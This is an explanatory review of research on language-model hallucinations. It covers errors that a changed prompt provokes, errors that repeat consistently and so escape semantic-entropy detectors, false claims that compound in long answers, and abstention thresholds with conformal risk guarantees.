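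In one experiment, researchers put a short text before each question whose answer the model knew, then took the model's most likely answer. In one version of the text, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, which contains deliberate misspellings, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard test, and the answers come from Bob, the weaker student, who only needs to pass. If the model's answer was now wrong, it had made an error despite knowing the right answer.

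The researchers measured certainty separately by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. These thresholds are fairly strict. With right and wrong answers in their natural proportions, the best threshold was lower and even more errors counted as certain.

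Post-training made the problem worse. Under the child prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral-7B's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the post-trained version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with more kinds of prompt and found that even instructions to be truthful could cause errors. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. Models answered 3% to 14% of known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, the questions and the type of prompt.

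The follow-up measured certainty using 56 prompts meant to resemble ordinary requests, which human annotators in a small study rated as neutral. Across models and measures, 9% to 43% of the errors passed the certainty threshold. The table gives the average percentages for four of the models.

| Model | First-token probability, TriviaQA | First-token probability, Natural Questions | Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, Natural Questions |
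|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 17.6 | 39.6 | 11.2 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 22.4 | 28.7 | 22.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 27.4 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, post-trained | 24.8 | 28.7 | 20.7 | 24.0 |

The semantic entropy columns are the most relevant to repeated answers. They show that for 11% to 31% of these errors, the sampled answers agreed about as much as they usually do when the model is right. Post-training raised this share for Mistral on both sets of questions.

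These percentages describe only errors on known questions, so they can sound larger than they are. On TriviaQA, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B got 66.0% of questions right in all six attempts and 30.6% wrong in all six. With a realistic prompt, it answered 5.2% of the known questions wrong, or about 3.4% of all questions. That is one such error for every nine questions it never got right. Even if 43% of these errors passed the threshold, those that passed would affect only about 1.5% of all questions.

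Both studies exclude misconceptions by design, since a model that has learned a myth would fail the six-answer test. They also tested only models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The school and student prompts were meant to provoke errors, so the error rates from those prompts don't describe ordinary use, though the neutral prompts in the follow-up come closer to it.

### Does the model still have the right answer?

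Six right answers out of six are good evidence that a model can answer a question. It is less clear whether the right answer is still available to the model after the prompt has changed. Simhi and colleagues tested this with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. They averaged the activations at the last token of right answers (*F*) and of wrong answers (*H*), and then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations (*E*) as it answered again:

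*E*′ = *E* + α(*F* − *H*),

where α sets the strength of the push. Steering supplies no facts, so it should help only where the model already has the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on questions that the model had never got right.

The difference supports the claim that the two groups are distinct, but most errors on known questions remained after steering. The method is therefore better evidence about the groups as a whole than about any single error. The test for knowledge also included three worked examples, while the altered prompts included only one, so some answers may have changed because the model had fewer examples rather than because of the wording.

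Two quite different prompts tended to produce confident errors on the same questions, which suggests the errors were not random. In the earlier study, Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors under the child prompt with those under the Alice and Bob prompt. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the two sets overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

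Different models, however, failed on mostly different questions. In the follow-up, the overlap between two models' errors on questions they both knew was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical sets. Models trained on similar text should share many of its misconceptions, so comparing answers with a second model could catch an error caused by the prompt more easily than a widely learned myth.

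### Which errors disappear when the wording changes?

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues started with wrong answers and looked for any condition that would produce the right one. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using paraphrases that added no hints, several instructions and five decoding settings, which control how the software picks tokens. They sorted the wrong answers twice, once with instructions that only asked for an answer and once with an added instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know".

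| Instructions | Right under at least one condition | Never right, never unsure | Never right, unsure at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One more instruction allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Most of the wrong answers therefore changed with a different wording, instruction or decoding setting. The 36% that didn't is an upper limit on the share that would never change, because testing more conditions can only lower that figure.

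The models did not necessarily know the answers to the other 62%. For the typical question in this group, only 17% of the 30 paraphrases produced the right answer for Gemma, and 13% for Llama. Some of those right answers could be luck. A model that guesses with a 5% chance of being right each time has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten independent attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. Real attempts are not independent, so luck would help less, but the test cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge that is hard to retrieve.

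This also explains why the result doesn't conflict with the small numbers from the previous experiments. Simhi and colleagues started with questions that a model nearly always gets right and found a few prompts that led it to answer them wrong. Kim and colleagues started with questions that a model got wrong and found a few prompts that led it to answer them correctly. A model can easily answer a question correctly on a few prompts and still be far from nearly always getting it right.

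A model can be wrong under every condition without giving the same wrong answer each time, as with the invented birthdays. Llama's responses under different decoding settings had exactly the same wording only 34% of the time, although the errors usually kept the same label. The 36% therefore does not estimate how many errors are consistent. An error can also be the same under every seed and still disappear when the question is reworded, as in the experiments by Simhi and colleagues. Sampling from several wordings of the question could expose such an error, but sampling repeatedly from one wording would not.

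When the models were allowed to say "I don't know", the share of errors on which they were never right and never unsure fell from 36% to 4%. But an error left this group if a model expressed uncertainty even once, under any condition. The result therefore shows that the models could express doubt about most of these questions, but not that they would do so when a user asked.

The remaining 4% were hard to detect. Seven uncertainty-based methods missed 50% of them on average, compared with 36% of the errors that a change of condition could correct. Under the answer-only instructions, the two figures were almost equal, at 34% and 36%. Results varied widely between methods, so the averages are only a rough guide.

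Errors that rewording the question can fix are also easier to correct with uncertainty-based methods. Among the errors they detected, these methods corrected about 30% of those that rewording could fix and about 4% of the others. The methods saw only the original question, not the paraphrases used to label the errors, so this difference doesn't follow merely from how the errors were labeled.

### False claims that follow from false claims

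In a long response, each new word depends on what the model has already written. Suppose a model writes that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, when the drug actually targets G12C. The D stands for aspartic acid, so if the model later explains the mutation, it will probably write that aspartic acid has replaced glycine. If the software samples this later sentence ten times, it may get the same false statement every time because each sample starts from text that already contains the error, even if the model's original choice between C and D was close to a coin toss.

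In the preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how false claims accumulate in long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was more likely to be false if the claim before it was false, by a factor that grew with model size from 1.08 to 1.71. The chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest, so the largest model's chance of a false claim after another false one would be about 50%.

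Some of this would happen even if one error never caused another, because a model that knows little about a subject will make many false claims about it. Chakrabarti reduced this problem with a separate analysis of only the responses that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained. But a model may know one part of a subject better than another, and neighbouring claims often concern the same detail, so uneven knowledge could still explain part of the effect.

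The title's claim that bigger models are less reliable depends on a relative measure. For each model, Chakrabarti estimated the rate of false claims at the start of a response and the percentage by which that rate rose by the end. The table gives these figures for LongFact++, a benchmark of long factual answers. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | False claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | False claims at the end | Rise in points |
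|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

The relative rise in the rate of false claims from the beginning of a response to its end is about eleven times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest, mainly because the biggest model starts with so few false claims. In percentage points, the rise is largest for the 4B model. The bigger models make fewer false claims at both the beginning and the end, but the relative rise grows with size, so a user who checks only the opening sentences of a large model's answer would overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

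Chakrabarti explains the accumulation by comparing the model with a stronger one. For each possible next token, let δ be the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the stronger model's probability. Averaged over the tokens that the model might choose, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ.

If the model gives G12C and G12D a probability of 0.5 each, and the stronger model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, δ is −0.59 for G12C and 1.61 for G12D. The average is 0.51 and the variance is 1.21. Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk". A high variance means that δ depends heavily on which token the software draws.

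The model's uncertainty rises at the start of a false claim but falls by half within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model takes three to five tokens to fall by half. For a short stretch, the model therefore has low uncertainty about its next words even though the stronger model still assigns them low probability. Chakrabarti argues that a score computed from the model's own probabilities cannot measure this risk, which is true because the risk is defined using a second model. Such a score could still be useful if it tended to be high when the risk was high.

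An intervention gives some evidence that the risk causes later errors. When the two models disagreed strongly, Chakrabarti adjusted the next-token probabilities to reduce the variance of δ without changing its average. The share of false claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% across six models from three families. However, some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge, because the adjustment uses that model's probabilities at each step and reduces the probability of the tokens that are least likely under that model.

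The preprint's most direct result for detection concerns semantic entropy. For this result, Chakrabarti checked the claims against the web rather than using the stronger model to decide which were false. He compared the first false claim in an unbroken run with the false claims that followed it.

| Model | Semantic entropy, first false claim | Semantic entropy, later false claims | Number of first claims | Number of later claims |
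|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims, and there were nearly four times as many of them. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore flag a smaller share of the later claims, and could warn the user about the first error in a run but miss most of the errors that follow.

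The comparison covers only false claims, so it doesn't show whether the detector would also be worse at ranking false claims above true ones. True claims may also have lower entropy later in a response, when the text before them leaves fewer ways to continue. If their entropy fell as much, false claims would still stand out, and lowering the threshold as the response went on could recover much of the loss.

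## How badly do detectors do on consistent errors?

A score that measures only disagreement can't distinguish a right answer repeated ten times from a wrong answer repeated ten times. Semantic entropy depends only on the share of samples with each meaning, not on which meaning is correct. If all ten answers to the sotorasib question name G12C, the entropy is 0, and if all ten name G12D, it is also 0. A 6–3–1 split also scores 0.90 whether the correct answer was given six times, once or not at all.

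This argument applies to any score computed only from group sizes, such as semantic entropy, the share of the most common answer, or the number of different answers. Grouping the answers more accurately doesn't help, because ten identical wrong answers belong in one group.

Such a score can even do worse than chance. Suppose every consistent error scores 0, and so does a share *g* of the right answers. A consistent error then ties with that share and looks more certain than the rest, so the AUROC is *g*/2. If 80% of the right answers score 0, the AUROC is 0.40.

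The argument doesn't cover the probability of the answer's tokens, P(True), stated confidence or probes, which use information other than the spread of answers. Only experiments can show whether these methods fail too. In an abstract model of the problem, *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that reliable detection is possible if the detector learns from both right answers and wrong answers labelled as wrong. Probes are trained on such examples, but the result doesn't guarantee that any particular probe works well.

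Answers can also vary widely when they are correct. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and found that larger models often wrote many different correct programs for the same task. They concluded that the entropy of the answers is not a robust measure of whether a model knows the answer. A model that always replies "I don't know" has low entropy, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out, so entropy cannot separate its refusals from confident right answers.

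### Testing the two kinds of error separately

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much worse detectors do on consistent errors. They took each model's answer at temperature zero and had Llama-3.1-70B mark it right or wrong, leaving out refusals. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5 and used two-way entailment to check whether all 16 had the same meaning. If they did, the error was consistent. A single different answer made it inconsistent, so the inconsistent group ranges from errors repeated in 14 of the 15 samples to errors that changed every time.

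They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. For each model and dataset, they built one test set in which all the errors were consistent and another in which all were inconsistent. The two sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset, with the range in brackets.

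| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) |
| Average token log-probability of the answer | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) |
| P(True) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) |

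Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting consistent ones, where it fell below chance in six of the eight combinations. Token probability fell below chance in two. P(True) and the probes were less accurate on consistent errors than on inconsistent ones in every combination, but they always stayed above chance.

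### How much of this follows from the selection?

The result for semantic entropy is nearly true by construction, because Tan and colleagues selected errors for agreement and then scored them with a measure of disagreement. If the detector's ten samples had come from the original 15, with the same grouping, every consistent error would have scored 0 and the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.5. Two of the eight AUROCs are above 0.5 (0.52 and 0.54), so the detector's samples, grouping or weighting must have differed somewhat.

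The selection also makes semantic entropy look better on inconsistent errors, because it removes every case where all the samples agree on a wrong answer. A user meets both kinds of error. If the right answers are the same in both test sets, and *w* is the share of errors that are consistent, the AUROC over all errors is a weighted average:

AUROC = *w* × (AUROC on consistent errors) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC on inconsistent errors).

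Based on the averages in the table, semantic entropy would score 0.84 and P(True) 0.78 if 10% of errors were consistent. If half were consistent, semantic entropy would score 0.67 and P(True) 0.73. They would score the same if about a third were consistent. Which detector is better therefore depends on what share of a model's errors are consistent.

The probe results are more informative, because the definition of a consistent error doesn't refer to the model's internal activations. Each probe trained on as many consistent errors as inconsistent ones, yet scores still dropped from 0.91 to 0.81 on consistent errors. Consistent errors therefore seem to resemble right answers in the model's activations more than other errors do, but they remain different enough for probes to be useful. The drop was bigger (from 0.89 to 0.75) when the training questions came from the other dataset, which is closer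 to how a deployed probe would work. Adding a second model's activations recovered part of the loss.

Some apparent consistent errors may be correct answers marked wrong. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) examined answers that had low entropy but counted as wrong. Some were real errors. For example, a model asked to divide a third by a half repeatedly computed 3 ÷ 0.5 and answered 6, with an entropy of 0. In other cases, the reference answer was wrong or the grader misjudged a correct answer, so a detector should not flag them.

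Wrong labels probably don't explain the whole drop. They could lower the same-dataset probe's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.81 on their own only if about a quarter of the consistent errors were actually correct answers. Tan and colleagues checked 300 of the grader's labels by hand and disagreed with one. But that check covered answers in general, and it may not have caught mistakes in the reference answers.

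### A test that avoids the circularity

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) also compared repeated and varying errors, then tried to remove the circularity. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that link several facts) and PopQA (questions about well-known and obscure subjects). They drew three answers per question and counted a question as an error only if none of the three contained the reference answer. They classed an error as repeated if at least two of the three answers matched, a looser rule than requiring 16 matching answers.

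Disagreement among the three answers detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 and varying errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. But this score was almost perfectly correlated with the measure used to sort the errors, so the researchers treat the gap as a description of the method rather than independent evidence. They then tested other signals on the same two groups of errors.

| Signal | AUROC on varying errors minus AUROC on repeated errors |
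|---|---|
| Disagreement among the extracted answers | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Different words in the full responses | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Different meanings of the full responses, from sentence embeddings | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Signals from generating a single response, LLaDA 8B | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| Signals from generating a single response, Dream 7B | 0.04 to 0.16 |

The signals based on full responses still measure the spread of the same samples used to sort the errors. Darshan and colleagues therefore drew 18 answers per question from LLaDA, used nine to sort the errors and scored the other nine. The gap in meaning was 0.29 on TriviaQA but only 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.02 on PopQA. These figures are rough because each dataset had only 50 questions, but they suggest that reusing the samples produced some of the original gap.

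The method in the last two rows avoids the problem because it doesn't compare samples. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill in its tokens over many steps. The researchers recorded when each token became fixed and how confident the model was before that, then trained a small classifier on this data. It reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors. All three gaps for LLaDA were statistically significant, but only one of the three for Dream was. Like the probe results, this suggests that repeated errors are harder to detect than other errors but can still be detected.

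### Do larger models make more consistent errors?

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error for nine model sizes, from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 70B and from Qwen2.5 3B to 72B. Inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models grew. The number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the total.

The charts show the trend, but the text doesn't give exact counts, so this example uses invented numbers to show why the trend matters. Suppose a small model makes 500 errors and a large one makes 200, with 100 consistent errors each. The consistent share rises from 20% to 50%. With the average AUROCs above, semantic entropy's overall AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.67, although the large model makes fewer than half as many errors.

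The count can stay stable even if the errors change, because a larger model might correct some repeated errors while becoming unanimous on others where the smaller model gave varying answers. The temperature was 0.5 for every size, so if larger models concentrate their probability more, a larger share of their errors will pass the unanimity test. All nine models were post-trained, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from differences in post-training.

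Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found a similar pattern using token probabilities. They counted wrong answers whose geometric mean token probability was at least 0.95. Across 22,267 questions, the post-trained Qwen3-8B gave 1,768 such answers and Qwen3-14B gave 2,061, although the larger model was more accurate. Another table in the preprint implies counts of 924 and 1,130, so the counts are unreliable, but the larger model has more confident errors in both tables.

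The share of errors that are consistent also depends on how two answers are judged to match. Darshan and colleagues first compared the words in the answers, then switched to two-way entailment, which is stricter. The table gives the share of errors that were repeated, as a range over the three datasets.

| Model | Matching by words (%) | Matching by entailment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77 | 20–44 |
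| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77 | 23–42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67 | 37–56 |
| Dream 7B | 16–30 | 7–20 |

Word matching and entailment disagree so much that neither gives a dependable estimate. Word matching may merge answers that differ in an important detail, while entailment may separate two wordings of the same answer. Dream had the lowest share under both. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers, so a score based on disagreement would flag only Dream's error.

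### Temperature, number of samples and type of question

Whether an error counts as consistent depends on the sampling temperature. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors from post-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and drew ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Mistral-7B: wrong answer persists (%) | Qwen3-8B: wrong answer persists (%) |
|---|---|---|
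| 0.2 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| 0.5 | 82.6 | 86.8 |
| 0.7 | 68.4 | 72.3 |
| 1.0 | 44.1 | 49.5 |

The preprint sometimes describes these figures as the share of errors that persist and sometimes as the share of new answers that repeat the error. Either way, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 nearly halves persistence. It does much less to produce the right answer, which appeared in only 12.4% and 10.8% of cases at temperature 1.

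Huang and colleagues also report that agreement among samples detected these errors barely better than chance at every temperature, with an AUROC of at most 0.55. That figure is doubtful because another table gives the same detector a false-positive rate of 0 to 8% at a setting that catches 95% of the errors, which would put its AUROC close to 1. The persistence figures don't depend on this comparison.

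Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, so they probably labeled as consistent many errors that would vary at temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used. If a wrong answer has a probability of 80% at temperature 1, halving the temperature raises the chance that 15 samples all repeat it from 4% to 40%. Sampling at temperature 1 would expose more of these errors, but it would also make right answers vary more, so the AUROC might not improve.

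Drawing more samples also makes unanimity rarer. If a wrong answer has a 95% chance of appearing in each draw, it appears in every draw 86% of the time with three samples, 46% with 15 and 8% with 50. At 99%, the figures are 97%, 86% and 61%. Extra samples make less difference under Darshan and colleagues' majority rule, because an answer that usually appears will keep its majority. For about 79% of LLaDA's errors, the label was the same with 18 samples as with three.

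Some sets of questions produce more persistent errors than others. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) sorted errors by whether they persisted when the prompt changed. Most errors persisted on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. Far more errors were random on Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, than on TruthfulQA, which suggests that the models were often guessing on the medical questions. This comparison varied the prompt, not the random seed, but it fits the low scores for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA reported earlier.

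Multiple-choice questions make disagreement harder to interpret. With four options, two random wrong answers match a third of the time, so errors sometimes agree by chance. Guessing also lowers the best score a detector can reach, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates this limit for Gemma 3 12B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. The model was right 38.6% of the time, and about half of those right answers were probably luck. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, against a limit of 0.735 rather than 1.

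### Reasoning models

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are a harder case to study, because they usually differ from other models in training as well. Althoubi used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning a user can switch on or off without changing the model. He drew eight answers to each question at temperature 0.6 and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched:

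*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer *a*. If five of the eight answers are wrong and four of those agree, *C* is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. The table gives the average over questions with at least two wrong answers. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are mathematics problems with open answers, and MMLU-Pro has ten options per question.

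| Questions | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons. The models also made fewer mistakes, so the averages with and without reasoning cover different questions. When Althoubi used only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, the increase remained in all nine comparisons with enough data.

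Agreement still detected errors well on these models. On MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.92 for the 8B model and 0.94 for the 32B model with reasoning on, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 with it off. Across the other four benchmarks, it was 0.81 and 0.83 with reasoning on, and 0.87 and 0.89 with it off. These figures cover all errors, not only consistent ones. Wrong answers to open-ended mathematics problems still differed often enough for agreement to help detect them. Reasoning also reduced the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right from 36.9% to 13.6%.

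The evidence on larger commercial models is more limited. Althoubi summarizes a 2026 study by Ding that drew 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Part of that agreement came from the order of the options, since shuffling them cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. The 48% is only a rough figure because students in a graduate course submitted the runs independently, without recording the exact model version. None of these studies tested detectors separately on the consistent errors of a leading 2026 model.

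## What does refusing uncertain answers achieve, and which errors remain?

In selective prediction, a system gives the model's answer if the answer's confidence score passes a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, for example by replying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person. Yang and colleagues trace the idea to Chow (1970), who worked out when a classifier should reject an input, given the penalties for a mistake and for a rejection.

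Coverage and risk describe the effect of refusing uncertain answers. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A stricter uncertainty threshold lowers coverage, which users accept in the hope that it also lowers risk.

### A worked example

How far risk falls depends on which errors the model makes. In an example with invented figures, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, 150 are inconsistent errors and 50 are consistent errors. With a loose threshold, the system refuses 80 of the right answers, 130 of the inconsistent errors and 3 of the consistent ones. The table shows what is left, and what might happen as the threshold tightens.

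| Threshold | Right answers given | Inconsistent errors given | Consistent errors given | Coverage | Risk | Consistent share of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 150 | 50 | 100% | 20.0% | 25% |
| Loose | 720 | 20 | 47 | 78.7% | 8.5% | 70% |
| Medium | 640 | 5 | 45 | 69.0% | 7.2% | 90% |
| Strict | 400 | 0 | 35 | 43.5% | 8.0% | 100% |

The loose threshold refuses 213 answers, 133 of them wrong, and cuts the risk by more than half. Most errors varied between samples before refusal, but 47 of the 67 that remain are consistent, meaning that the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples.

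Tightening the threshold further achieves little. Moving from loose to medium refuses another 97 answers, of which 17 are wrong. Moving from medium to strict refuses another 255, of which only 15 are wrong. A stricter threshold lowers the risk only if the newly refused answers are wrong more often than the answers given before. At the strict threshold the risk rises because only 5.9% of the newly refused answers are wrong, compared with 7.2% of all the answers given at the medium threshold.

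The risk rises in the last row because I assumed that consistent errors look more certain than many right answers, as they did for semantic entropy in most of the tests by Tan and colleagues. If a score mixed consistent errors evenly among the right answers, the risk would level off at 50/850, or 5.9%, once all inconsistent errors were refused. If a score ranked consistent errors somewhat below right answers, as P(True) and probes did in the same tests, the risk could keep falling, but many right answers would be refused too.

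The strict threshold still gives the fewest wrong answers in total, 35 compared with 50 at the medium threshold, so it is better for someone who wants to limit wrong answers. It is worse for someone who wants to know how far to trust the answers the system does give.

### The risk–coverage curve

Comparing two systems at a single threshold can be misleading. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all questions, the first model gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% versus 8%) but also fewer right ones (4.95% versus 72%). These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to refuse, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most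 confident about.

The usual solution is to plot the risk at every level of coverage. This gives a risk–coverage curve, and the area under it, AURC, summarizes it in one number:

AURC = ∫ r(*c*) d*c*, for coverage *c* from 0 to 1,

where r(*c*) is the risk at coverage *c*. Lower is better. In the *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues used the mirror image, the area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC). It averages the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system refuses more and more of the most uncertain questions, so higher is better.

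Both areas depend on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the score. If a model is right 80% of the time and its score is useless, the accuracy of the remaining answers stays at 80% and the AURAC is 0.80. If the score ranks every error last, the remaining answers are all correct at any coverage up to 80%, and the AURAC is 0.98. An AURAC of 0.85 would therefore be poor for this model, but a model that is right 60% of the time could not reach it with a useless score. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for this by rescaling the area so that random refusals score 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

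### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The standard way to choose the threshold is to collect questions with known answers, called a calibration set, and see how many errors each threshold would let through. Conformal methods add a guarantee about new questions.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, sampled several answers to each question from a Gemini Pro model, asked the model which of them matched, and used the number of matches as the score. They then set the lowest threshold that satisfies

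(*W* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *n* is the number of calibration questions, *W* is the number that the system would answer wrongly at that threshold, and α is the highest acceptable error rate. The added 1 treats the next, unseen question as if the system will get it wrong.

Suppose the 1,000 invented answers are the calibration set and α is 7%. The loose threshold lets through 67 errors, and (67 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) is 6.8%, which is below α, so the threshold passes. The chance that the next question gets a wrong answer is then at most 7%, whatever the model and however poor the score. This chance is an average over possible calibration sets and new questions. The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, which means roughly that it comes from the same source and that any order of the questions would have been equally likely.

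The guarantee limits wrong answers to 7% of all questions on average, and a refusal counts as a question without an error. The error rate among the answers a user sees can therefore be higher than 7%. The loose threshold meets the limit although 8.5% of its answers are wrong. A system that refused 90 of 100 questions and answered 6 of the other 10 wrongly would also meet the limit on average.

Other methods bound the error rate among the answers given. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) counts the errors among the calibration answers that pass each threshold, computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, and keeps the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the target. This requires enough marked answers. With 25 answers and no errors, the 95% upper bound is still 11.3%, so the method could not certify a 10%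 target. It would need at least 29 answers, all correct.

A guarantee of this kind doesn't help the system recognize consistent errors, but they appear in the calibration set, so the procedure counts them and refuses more answers to stay within the limit. If the invented system had to keep the risk among its answers below 5%, it couldn't use any of the thresholds in the table and might have to refuse every question.

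Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, show what must be given up to guarantee a limit on risk, using three small models on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. They aimed for a risk of at most 10%, allowing a 5% chance of exceeding it.

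| Model | Risk when always answering | Average risk with the threshold | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 7.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 6.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 5.4% | 29.4% |

All three average risks are within the target, but Gemma reaches it only by refusing seven in ten questions. Across 500 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves, the risk exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of splits, about twice the nominal 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. Chance variation in the test halves probably contributed too, since a threshold with a true risk of 9% would sometimes have a measured risk above 10% on a few hundred answers.

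A low error target isn't always achievable. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) bounds both the chance that the system answers and the chance that an answer is right. Across six datasets, its method had higher average accuracy on the questions it answered than a broad set of alternatives, but that average was 75.0%, so on average a quarter of its answers were still wrong.

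### When the questions change

The guarantee holds on average over questions like those in the calibration set. It can fail for a particular kind of question, or overall if the questions no longer resemble that set.

Salem and colleagues tested this by calibrating a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then evaluating it on a mixture in which half were hard. The risk exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. A single threshold is too strict for easy questions and too loose for hard ones, so a harder mixture produces more errors. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the figures fell to 0%, 0% and 11%.

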